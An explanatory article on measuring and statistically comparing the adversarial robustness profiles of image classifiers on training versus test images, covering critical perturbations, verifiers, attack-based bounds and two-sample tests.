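# Do training and test images show the same robustness profile? A check on whether adversarial robustness generalises

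## What is being compared, and why?

Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep its correct answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. Some images withstand much larger alterations than others, even with the same classifier, so a full description of its robustness is a spread of values over many images. Developers fit a classifier to one collection of images and then use it on others. Is the spread the same for the images it learned from as for new ones?

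### Classifiers, small changes and two ways of training

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image's pixel values and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm runs through a collection of labelled images, the training set, and adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class little weight. Developers keep a further collection from the same source, the test set, out of training. Its images are called test images or held-out images. The research repeatedly uses two datasets, each with a training and a test set: MNIST, which contains small grey handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

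A network can classify test images almost perfectly and still fail on altered copies that a person would read easily. Copies altered to make the network fail are called adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network that classified 99.2% of test images correctly. When they shifted the pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in whichever direction raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

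The size of such a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting all of them by 0.01 gives a change of 0.01 in l∞ and 0.28 in l2, while shifting one pixel by 0.28 gives a change of 0.28 in both. A perturbation size, usually written ε, therefore means little unless the norm is given, and a comparison between two sets of images has to use the same norm for both.

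Standard training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th image and its label, it looks for

minimum over θ of the average of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts a worst case inside the average:

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ].

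Here δ is a change to the image. An attack searches the neighbourhood of radius ε around each training image for the change that raises the loss most, and the network learns from the altered image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the neighbourhood. On MNIST, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy at ε = 0.3 against the strongest attack they tried.

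### From one image to a profile

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. The critical perturbation of a correctly classified image is its distance to that boundary. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, define it in two steps. A network is ε-robust on an image x₀ if every image closer to x₀ than ε gets the same class as x₀. The critical perturbation, or critical ε, is the largest ε for which this holds:

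c(x₀) = max { ε : f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < ε }.

We can draw this for an image with only two pixels. In the l∞ norm, a square centred on x₀ grows until it touches the boundary, and c(x₀) is half its side length. In the l2 norm, the growing shape is a disc.

The robustness profile of a network on a set of images is the distribution of these values, drawn as a cumulative curve:

F(ε) = share of images with c(x) < ε.

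Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call it a critical ε distribution. The more familiar measure is robust accuracy at ε, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. It comes straight off the curve. A network that withstands every change smaller than 0.05 also withstands every change smaller than 0.03, so an image passes the test at ε exactly when its critical perturbation is at least ε. Hence, as Kielhöfer and colleagues show,

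robust accuracy at ε = share of images with c(x) ≥ ε = 1 − F(ε).

If the curve stands at 0.92 above some ε, robust accuracy there is 8%. (Some definitions require the critical value to exceed ε strictly, which matters only for an image that sits exactly at ε.)

The formula leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Bosman and colleagues drop these because they have no correct classification for a perturbation to change. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, count them as failures from ε = 0 onwards. Under this second approach, robust accuracy over all images is a × (1 − F(ε)), where a is ordinary accuracy. The choice affects any comparison of training with test images. Suppose a network classifies 99% of training images and 90% of test images correctly, and at some ε half of the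 correctly classified images in each set are still classified correctly. Robust accuracy is then 50% for both sets if the errors are dropped, but 49.5% for training images and 45% for test images if they are counted, a difference that comes entirely from ordinary accuracy.

Comparing whole curves is useful because nobody has a good reason for picking one ε. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to free the analysis from that choice. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 still reported results at a single threshold only. The choice of ε can change which network appears more robust. Bosman and colleagues compared two MNIST networks on training images. At ε = 0.012, a widely used value, the first had a robust accuracy of 93% and the second 100%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed,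 with 66% for the first and 49% for the second. Current rankings of networks built to resist attack also depend on ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved ε away from the benchmark's reference value in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five or more places in the l2 ranking.

### Ten images

The same thing can happen with one network and two sets of images. For example, five training images might have critical perturbations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, and five test images might have 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, with all ten images correctly classified.

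Each curve plots the share of images with a critical value smaller than a given perturbation size. The training curve starts at zero and rises by one fifth at 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, where it reaches the top. The test curve rises by the same amount at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. A higher curve means that more images have already failed. The test curve is never below the training curve, though the two coincide for much of the range.

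To read robust accuracy at ε = 0.045, go up from that point. Both curves stand at two fifths, so three of five images survive in each set. Other choices of ε give other answers:

| ε | Training images that survive | Test images that survive | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points |
| 0.025 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.035 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points |
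| 0.045 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.055 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.065 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 points |
| 0.075 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.085 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20 points |

The last column is the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on held-out images at the same ε. This equals F(ε) for the test images minus F(ε) for the training images. Papers commonly report the gap at one ε and for one attack; *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, uses a ten-step PGD attack. In the toy example, someone who tested only at 0.045 would correctly report no gap, while testing only at 0.035 would correctly give a gap of 20 points. The mean critical perturbation is 0.054 for the training images and 0.046 for the test images, a small advantage that testing only at 0.045 would not reveal. But each set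 has only five images, so 20 points is a single image, and an advantage of this size could easily be luck.

### Why training images may flatter a network

Training can shape the network's decision boundary around the images it uses. Adversarial training does this directly, by finding a point near a training image that the network misclassifies and then pushing the boundary farther from the image. Test images get no such updates, so the boundary around them moves only to the extent that training on other images generalises. Standard training doesn't search for misclassified points, so any extra room around its training images would be a by-product. A profile measured on training images may therefore overstate how robust the network will be for its users.

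Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how large the gap between training and test robustness could be in principle. They start from a classifier that is accurate on unaltered images but easy to fool, and assume that images of different classes lie more than 2δ apart, for some chosen radius δ. They then build a new classifier that returns a training image's own label for any input within δ of that image, and copies the old classifier everywhere else. Every training image now has a critical perturbation of at least δ, and accuracy on unaltered images stays high, but test images farther than δ from every training image have no guaranteed gain in robustness. The extra parameters this construction needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of training images times the number of pixels, while a classifier that is robust on unseen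 images can, in the worst case, need a number of parameters exponential in the number of pixels.

Training may not find a solution that has been proved to exist, so Li and Li also adversarially trained a small network on 20 artificial examples. It correctly classified 100% of training examples and 98.5% of test examples without an attack, and 100% and 17.5% under attack. The permitted perturbation was as large as the signal that marked the class, so an attacker could completely erase that signal from a test example. Because the setting was this harsh, the 17.5% is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

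In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of real photographs, with random ones, which left nothing to learn that could apply to a new image. TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, though plain PGD training failed to converge. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy on its training images without having learned anything useful for new ones.

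With true labels, whether robustness generalises depends on the data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), robust accuracy on MNIST was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists this gap as a persistent challenge, together with robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves robustness on training images but reduces it on held-out ones. Yet Bosman and colleagues (2025) compared whole robustness profiles and found no statistically significant difference between training and test images.

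### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A network's accuracy generalises if it classifies unaltered test images about as well as unaltered training images. Its robustness generalises if the two profiles show that test images tolerate perturbations as large as training images do. Neither comparison determines whether the network is robust at all, which depends on how large the critical perturbations are.

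A network can do well on any one of these questions and badly on another. The small network that Li and Li trained generalised well in accuracy and very badly in robustness. Two profiles can also match because both are bad. Dividing all ten critical values in the toy example by 100 keeps the shapes of the curves and leaves the largest gap between them at one image in five, but no image in either set then survives at ε = 0.045.

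The two profiles can also match because the network ignores its input. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks, trained against a strong attack, ended up giving the same class to every image. Since no perturbation can change that answer, the few images in the favoured class have unlimited critical perturbations in both the training set and the test set. The profiles then agree perfectly, although the classifier is right only about one time in ten. Useful networks also lose accuracy when they are made robust, but less severely. On CIFAR-10 with l∞ perturbations, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the ordinary accuracy of robust models is about 12 points below that of the best standard model, and about 7.6 points below when the architectures match.

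## How is the critical perturbation of an image measured?

No formula gives the critical perturbation of an image directly, so researchers search for it by testing different perturbation sizes. For each size ε, they run a complete verifier, a program that either proves that no perturbation up to ε changes the class or returns one that does. Each result narrows the range that contains the critical value. The verifier is needed because infinitely many altered images lie within any given distance of the original, and trying only some of them cannot prove that the network is robust, although it can reveal a failure.

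### Halving the interval

For MNIST, Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 perturbation sizes in the l∞ norm, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each query runs the verifier at one of these sizes. An image that is safe at one size is safe at all smaller ones, so each answer determines the result for about half of the remaining sizes.

For an image whose exact critical perturbation is 0.0035, the search starts in the middle of the grid, at 0.199, where the verifier finds a perturbation that changes the class. That rules out the upper half. The search then tries 0.099, 0.049, 0.023, 0.011 and 0.005, and the image fails at each. At 0.003 the verifier proves it safe. The grid has no value between 0.003 and 0.005, so the search stops after seven queries and Bosman and colleagues record 0.003. Their recorded values are lower bounds, at most one grid step too small if the verifier answers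 every query.

Each query is hard to answer. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which case applied to each neuron, the network would be a linear function and easy to check, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. BaB, the verifier that Bosman and colleagues used for most of their MNIST networks, uses branch and bound. It computes limits on the network's outputs over the whole neighbourhood of the image. If no output within these limits would change the class, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose to decide, BaB splits the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter limits for each.

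This is why some values of ε take much longer than others. Loose limits are enough for a proof when ε is far below the critical perturbation, and class-changing perturbations are plentiful and easy to find when it is far above. Near the critical value, where the search always ends up, the program may have to split many times. *SoK* (2020), a survey of verification methods, notes that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

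Some programs look for the smallest class-changing perturbation directly instead of searching over values of ε. Bosman and colleagues mention one, an adapted verifier called MarabouOpt, but chose to search over ε because that works with any verifier.

### Running several queries at once

Ordinary binary search can't choose the next query until the current one finishes, and nobody knows beforehand how long a query will take. Bosman and colleagues therefore adapted k-binary search, which divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts and runs k queries on the same image at once.

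With k = 2 on the MNIST grid, the first two queries would be at about 0.133 and 0.267. If the image fails at 0.133, it must also fail at 0.267, so the program cancels the second query. If the verifier first proves the image safe at 0.267, the query at 0.133 is redundant. Other answers leave the second query open. For example, if the verifier proves the image safe at 0.133, the program lets the query at 0.267 continue and starts a new one in the middle of the remaining range.

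Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k on 1,147 pairs of a network and a training image, using 12 MNIST networks with standard training. The times in this table are averages per image, converted from seconds:

| Queries at once (k) | Average number of queries | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 11.78 | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 18.33 | 1.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
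| 8 | 28.51 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 16 | 22.46 | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours |

The setting k = 2 needed the fewest queries. If speed matters more and spare processors are available, k = 8 is a better choice, though nearly half of its queries were cancelled. Elapsed time rose again at k = 16, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to queries on the same machine sharing memory. All five settings produced the same recorded values.

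Memory failures may explain much of the apparent advantage of k = 2 over plain halving (k = 1) in the number of queries. In theory, plain halving needs at most 8 queries on this grid, but it took 12.68 on average and 74 in the worst case. Of its 14,547 queries, 5,643 (39%) ran out of memory, compared with about 1% at k = 2. The theory behind k-binary search also assumes at most one missing answer per search, which Bosman and colleagues conclude is unrealistic for neural networks.

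### When no answer comes

Bosman and colleagues stopped each query after one hour. Suppose the verifier proves an image safe at 0.003, runs out of time at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a class-changing perturbation at 0.009. The critical value then lies between 0.003 and 0.009. They record the lower bound, 0.003, and call the distance to the upper bound, here 0.006, the verification gap. If every query returns an answer, the gap equals one grid step. They call it a critical termination when at least one query between the two bounds ends without an answer.

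Critical terminations were rare for the 12 MNIST networks with standard training, affecting 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs (2.65%) across training and test images. Bosman and colleagues describe this as a share of queries, but 2,301 is the number of pairs. The networks are small and fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

Adversarial training and convolutional layers, which scan an image patch by patch, made the work much harder. These are some of the results for MNIST test images:

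| MNIST network | Training | Critical terminations | Mean lower bound | Average verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn (fully connected) | standard | 4.9% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| nn (fully connected) | PGD | 35.1% | 0.268 | 0.003 |
| convSmall (convolutional) | standard | 76.3% | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| convSmall (convolutional) | PGD | 98% | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| convMedG (convolutional) | PGD, radius 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.133 | 0.053 |

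The share of images with a critical termination can mislead unless the width of the gap is also reported. For the PGD-trained fully connected network, more than a third of the images had a critical termination, but the average gap was only about 1% of the mean lower bound, so the measured profile is still precise. For convMedG, the gap was 40% of the mean lower bound. On MNIST, between 73% and 100% of test images had a critical termination for the convolutional networks, whether or not Bosman and colleagues used adversarial training.

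On CIFAR-10, a low share of critical terminations can even be a bad sign. A ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, had critical terminations on only 3.3% of test images after training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. But for 59.5% of the images the verifier answered no queries, so there were no two bounds for a missing answer to fall between. For a PGD-trained fully connected network on CIFAR-10, values remained for only 17 of 100 training images and 18 of 100 test images, which leaves very little to compare. Bosman and colleagues counted 219 time-outs and 7,829 other errors for this network, so a longer time limit alone would have resolved few of these queries.

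Newer verifiers still leave some queries unanswered. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents one for the l0 norm, which counts how many pixels an attacker changes. With a limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network, it verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases (87.8%). It verified 99.8% of cases with changes to three pixels and 86.6% of those with changes to five. These figures aren't comparable with l∞ results, but they illustrate how missing answers are spread unevenly along the profile whenever a verifier's success depends on ε.

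### What a profile costs

At k = 2, the profiles of the 12 small MNIST networks took 8,132 hours of processor time and 4,283 hours of elapsed time, which would be almost six months if the searches ran one after another. The time per network ranged from 49 to 550 hours. The networks have between about 42,000 and 2.9 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and Bosman and colleagues used only the first 100 training and 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. At the average of 1.9 hours per image, all 10,000 MNIST test images would take more than two years for a single network.

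Critical perturbations take longer to compute for robust networks. For the fully connected network nn, the number of time-outs rose from 3 with standard training to 209 after FGSM training and 178 after PGD training. The average time per image rose from about one hour to about five. This complicates a study of whether robustness generalises, because the networks trained to be robust are the hardest to measure.

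### Cheaper estimates from above and below

An attack is much faster than a complete verifier, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the critical perturbation. If the attack changes the class at some distance from the image, the critical perturbation is at most that distance and could be much smaller.

*Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks* (Berger, Eberhardt, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier in the search over ε with an attack such as PGD. Wünsch (2026) reports in *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* that attack-based methods run two to four orders of magnitude faster than complete verification, and describes their upper bounds as near-optimal. This speed allowed Wünsch to measure profiles on 10,000 test images per dataset, including profiles of large CIFAR-10 networks,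 with a 40-step PGD attack at each perturbation size. According to ADA-research's *How to guides*, VERONA, the software package from Bosman and colleagues, now includes FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack (an ensemble of attacks) as well as verifiers.

A binary search that uses an attack can overestimate an image's critical perturbation, a weakness that a complete verifier doesn't share. When the attack fails, the search treats the image as safe at that perturbation size and tries larger ones, although the failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. On a grid from 0 to 0.8, like the one that Wünsch used for MNIST, the first query is at about 0.4. If the attack misses an adversarial example there, the recorded value will be above 0.4, even if a much smaller perturbation would change the classification. A miss near the end of the search raises the recorded value by only a grid step or two.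 Attacks can miss because they take too few steps, because the steps are the wrong size, or because the network's gradients, which determine the direction of each step, are uninformative.

Another option is to perturb the image in small steps and stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested this on CIFAR-10 networks. Large steps overestimated the distances and made them cluster at a few values, while smaller steps gave tighter bounds but took longer. They settled on steps of 0.0003 in the l∞ norm. They also found that several attacks in a popular software library were unsuitable for measuring distance. Its versions of PGD, for instance, continued after the class had changed until they reached the maximum permitted perturbation.

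No single attack was best on every image, so Siedel and colleagues ran two and kept the smaller distance. This is always valid because the smaller of two upper bounds is still an upper bound. The best attack to combine with PGD depended on the norm. In l2 it was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which took about 40 times as long on the standard network. In l∞ they chose HopSkipJump, which needs only the network's output and so also works without access to its parameters.

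Lower bounds come from incomplete verifiers. They compute limits on the network's outputs much as a complete verifier does, but without splitting the problem until it is decided. The result is either a proof or no verdict, and the largest ε with a proof is a certified radius. Wünsch sums up the order of the three quantities as

certified radius ≤ critical perturbation ≤ distance found by an attack.

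*SoK* reports that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius of at least some fixed fraction of the true one. A quickly computed lower bound may still be close to the true radius in practice, but this isn't guaranteed for every network.

Researchers can also run both kinds of search on the same image. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) did this, using PGD to find an upper bound on the critical perturbation and incomplete verifiers to find a lower bound. The tightest of these verifiers, though incomplete, needed so much computation that the experiment covered only ten samples.

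Some scores estimate a lower bound on the critical perturbation but do not guarantee one. CLEVER, a widely used example, samples points around an image, measures how steeply the network's output changes there, and uses the steepest slopes to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Siedel and colleagues compared CLEVER scores in the l2 norm with attack distances, which a true lower bound can never exceed. For the standard network, the score exceeded the attack distance on about 37% of images with the smallest samples. With the largest samples this still happened on 15%, and computing the scores for 500 images took 18.5 hours. For an adversarially trained network, the error rate was similar, about 14%, but the scores were also very loose, with a mean of 0.40 against a mean attack distance of 1.78.

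### How far to trust the verifier

A complete verifier's guarantee holds only if its code is correct and rounding errors don't matter. If it wrongly reports that a perturbation changes the class, anyone can catch the error by applying the perturbation to the image and running the network. A false proof that no such perturbation exists is harder to catch. The best quick test is to attack the image within the radius that the verifier declared safe, as Siedel and colleagues in effect did with CLEVER. A successful attack refutes the proof, but a failed one makes it only somewhat more credible. False proofs push critical values up, so they affect a profile in much the same way as a weak attack.

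The 2025 study also had several failures that were easier to notice. Bosman and colleagues started from 15 fully connected MNIST networks with standard training and left out three because of inconsistent inputs and memory errors. They also dropped a traffic-sign network because α,β-CROWN, the verifier they used for the harder cases, produced errors on it. They list α,β-CROWN as the winner of the field's annual competition in each year from 2021 to 2024. The agreement between the five values of k is reassuring about the search, but it is little evidence that the verifier is correct, since all five relied on the same one.

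### How errors create or hide a difference

A measurement error may do little harm to the comparison if it affects training and test images equally, but it can create a false gap if it affects one set more. Suppose 100 training images and 100 test images all have critical perturbations below 0.15. If an attack fails on 20 of the training images and 5 of the test images at that size, the search records larger values for them. Robust accuracy at 0.15 then appears to be 20% on training images and 5% on test images, a gap of 15 points when the true gap is zero. This pattern is plausible after adversarial training, which corrects the network at the points that a similar attack reached around the training images. Other class-changing perturbations that the attack misses may remain nearby. Running a different, stronger attack with the same settings on both sets is a sensible check.

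Time-outs have the opposite effect and lower the recorded values. If a verifier can prove nothing beyond ε = 0.05 for some network, a training image with a critical perturbation of 0.12 and a test image with one of 0.08 are both recorded as 0.05. If this happens often, both profiles shrink towards zero and become more alike, which can hide a real advantage of the training images.

A coarse grid can also hide differences between training and test images, even without time-outs. For CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues used steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so they could not detect differences smaller than that. Two convolutional networks with standard training had a mean recorded value of 0.000 on both training and test images. For one of them, a ResNet, the average verification gap was about one grid step, which suggests that most of the images with an answer failed at the first step above zero.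 Wünsch used steps of 0.001 on comparable networks and found median upper bounds of 0.002 to 0.004, so any differences would be in the range that the coarser grid could not resolve.

Leaving images out of the profiles can also bias the comparison between training and test sets. Wünsch points out that a network with low ordinary accuracy can look more robust than it is, because profiles exclude misclassified images and the remaining images may be more robust. Networks usually classify training images more accurately than test images, so the training profile may include fragile images of a kind that the test profile excludes. This would make the training advantage look smaller. Images on which every query fails also bias the comparison if they are more common in one set, though the direction of that bias is harder to predict.

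With both bounds in hand, one can work out how much the missing answers matter. At any ε,

share of images proved safe ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of images not yet broken.

Suppose that at ε = 0.15 a verifier proves 45 of 100 training images safe, finds adversarial examples for 30 and leaves 25 undecided, while for 100 test images the numbers are 40, 35 and 25. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 70% on the training images and between 40% and 65% on the test images. The robust generalisation gap could be anywhere from −20 points (45 − 65) to +30 points (70 − 40). Comparing only the lower bounds would give a gap of 5 points.

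For the fully connected MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues examined in this way, the profiles of lower and upper bounds did not differ significantly, so it hardly matters which one a comparison uses. For the PGD-trained convolutional networks, the two profiles did differ significantly, even for the same images and network. Comparing training and test images on these networks therefore requires allowing for critical perturbations known only within an interval. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake the verifier's limits for a property of the network.

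## Which statistical tests compare the two profiles, and how do they work?

Two samples of images almost never give identical curves, even when training has had no effect on robustness. A two-sample test measures how far apart the curves are and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would separate them at least that much. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

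### The null hypothesis

"Chance alone" needs a precise meaning. The network stays fixed throughout. Let F_train(ε) be the share of correctly classified images in its whole training set with a critical perturbation below ε, and let F_new(ε) be the same share in the population that the test images come from. The null hypothesis is

F_train(ε) = F_new(ε) for every ε.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the curves differ at some ε, in either direction. The conclusion applies only to the network tested. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start would give another network with its own two curves, so a claim about a training method needs tests on several networks.

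Standard two-sample tests assume that the values are independent draws. Random sampling makes this assumption reasonable for training images, even though the network's parameters depend on all of them, because the hypothesis concerns the finished network. Once training ends, each of the 60,000 MNIST training images has one fixed critical perturbation. Picking 100 images at random gives nearly independent draws from these values, regardless of how training produced them. Sampling without replacement introduces a slight dependence, but with 100 out of 60,000 this makes no practical difference. If training pushed the decision boundary away from the training images, their critical perturbations are larger, and the test should detect this effect.

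The images have to be selected at random. Taking the first 100 is valid only if the order of the images is unrelated to their robustness. Bosman and colleagues describe their MNIST training images as the first 100 in one place and as random in another. They drew their CIFAR-10 images at random. Misclassified images can be dropped after a random draw, because the rest are still a random sample of the correctly classified ones. The test images must also not have been used in training, including to decide when to stop training or which network to keep.

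Taken literally, the null hypothesis is slightly too strict. A training set is a finite sample, so its curve would differ a little from the population's even if being used in training had no effect on an image's robustness. By a standard inequality, the probability that the curve for n random images is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 60,000 images, the difference stays below 0.006 with at least 95% probability, which is far too small to detect in a study with a few hundred images.

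### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Let F_n be the observed curve for n training images and G_m the one for m test images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest vertical distance between them, the KS distance:

D = maximum over ε of |F_n(ε) − G_m(ε)|.

The height of each curve gives robust accuracy, so D is the largest absolute robust generalisation gap across all ε. It also measures how well a single cut-off on the critical perturbation could separate training images from others, which matters for membership inference. In the toy example with five training and five test images, the curves are at most one fifth apart, so D = 0.2.

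The p-value shows whether a distance of 0.2 is large. If the null hypothesis is true and no two values are equal, the training and test values are equally likely to appear in any order along the ε axis. The p-value is the share of these orders that give a D at least as large as the observed one. Five training and five test values can appear in 252 orders. D is at least 0.2 in all of them, because the smallest value belongs to one of the two sets and raises that set's curve by a fifth before the other curve moves. The p-value in the toy example is therefore 1, and the single tie, at 0.05, doesn't change this. A distance of 0.8 would have a p-value of 20/252, or 0.079, so with five images per set only complete separation is significant.

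Larger samples have far too many orders to list. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, give a recursion that counts them. Let B(i, j) be the number of ways to arrange the first i training values and j test values so that the two curves never get as far apart as the observed distance d. Start with B(0, 0) = 1 and fill in the rest with

B(i, j) = B(i − 1, j) + B(i, j − 1) if |i/n − j/m| < d, and 0 otherwise,

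where B is zero if i or j is negative. The p-value is 1 − B(n, m) divided by the total number of orders. Rounding errors can spoil the result for large samples, a problem that *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (2021) solves by rewriting the recursion.

Many analysts use a large-sample formula instead. As both samples grow, the probability that √(nm/(n+m)) · D exceeds a number λ approaches

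2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …).

The first term dominates. Setting 2e^(−2λ²) to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, so a difference is significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

With 100 images in each set, the threshold is 0.192. This matches the exact calculation, which gives a p-value of 0.054 for a distance of 0.19 and 0.036 for a distance of 0.20. With five images per set, the threshold is 0.86, which again requires complete separation. The large-sample formula is sometimes less accurate. For samples of 100 and 80 and a distance of 0.12, it gives a p-value of 0.544, whereas Cui and colleagues calculate an exact value of 0.506.

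### Why ties matter

Both calculations assume that critical perturbations vary continuously, so that no two are equal. But the values are recorded on a grid, so many images share the same one. For the MNIST networks with standard training, nearly all recorded values lie below 0.2, where the grid has only 100 points for about 200 images.

Ties make the textbook p-values too large. The formula assumes distinct values, so the curves rise one image at a time and can separate by chance at each step. When several images from both sets share a grid point, they enter together, and any gap that would have opened between the curves partway through disappears. Chance therefore produces large distances less often than the formula predicts.

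In an extreme case, a search on a coarse grid might record only two values, 0 and 1/255. Suppose it records 1/255 for 60 of 100 training images and 44 of 100 test images, so that the curves differ at a single point, by 0.16. The correct p-value, calculated for 200 values of which 104 are 1/255, is 0.033. The textbook p-value is about 0.15, which makes the difference seem unremarkable.

Bosman and colleagues justify using the KS test on their grids by noting that it also applies to variables that are not continuous. Ties do not cause extra false alarms, but they make the test reject too rarely, which is a problem for a study whose main finding is the absence of a difference. No corrected table would work in general, because the distribution of the KS statistic depends on how many ties there are and where they occur, as *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (2025) explains.

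A permutation test solves the problem by generating the reference distribution from the data. Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki (2024), in *The power of visualizing distributional differences*, describe the version for the KS distance:

1. Compute D for the n training values and m test values.
2. Put all n + m values in one pool.
3. Draw n values from the pool at random, without replacement. Treat them as the training set and the rest as the test set, and compute D again.
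4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example s = 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose D is at least as large as the original. The p-value is (count + 1)/(s + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "training" and "test" carry no information about the values, so the original labelling is as likely as any shuffle. Every shuffle contains the same ties as the original data, so the comparison is fair on any grid. The test also works for small samples. With 9,999 shuffles, the random error in a p-value near 0.05 is about 0.002.

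The shuffles must match how the images were chosen. If an analyst took a fixed number of images from each class, as Bosman and colleagues did for traffic signs, the training and test labels should be shuffled only within each class. The guarantee also covers only the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. For the hypothesis that one curve never rises above the other, *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* could not show that a permutation test keeps its error rate when there are ties, unless the test breaks those ties at random.

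Comparing two separate random samples of training images is a good check on the whole procedure, because the null hypothesis is then true by design. Bosman and colleagues did something similar for five MNIST networks, comparing their 100 training images with 400 others. The KS p-values ranged from 0.296 to 0.995, so the test gave no false positives, though five comparisons are too few to estimate the false positive rate.

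### Tests that look for other differences

The KS distance D depends only on the widest gap between the two curves, and the gap can only be small near the ends of the profile. Suppose 10 of 100 test images and none of 100 training images fail at ε = 0.01, and the two curves coincide from slightly above 0.01 onwards. D is then 0.10, with a p-value of about 0.70. A comparison of robust accuracy at 0.01, if planned in advance, would have given a p-value of 0.0015. Konstantinou and colleagues also describe the KS test as most sensitive near the median and weak in the tails. This is a serious drawback for robustness because the lower tail contains the images that are easiest to attack.

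Other tests summarise the same two samples differently. The last column gives each result for the ten toy images, none of which comes close to significance:

| Test or measure | What it uses | What it detects best | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | largest gap between the curves | a wide gap near the middle of the profile | D = 0.2 |
| Mann-Whitney | ranks of the values | a shift of most values in one direction | U/(nm) = 0.58 |
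| t-test | means | a shift in the mean | t = 0.47 |
| Cramér-von Mises | squared gaps along the whole profile | moderate gaps over a wide range | 0.04 |
| Anderson-Darling | squared gaps, with extra weight at the ends | differences in the tails | 0.32 |
| Wasserstein distance | area between the curves | large movements in ε | 0.008 |

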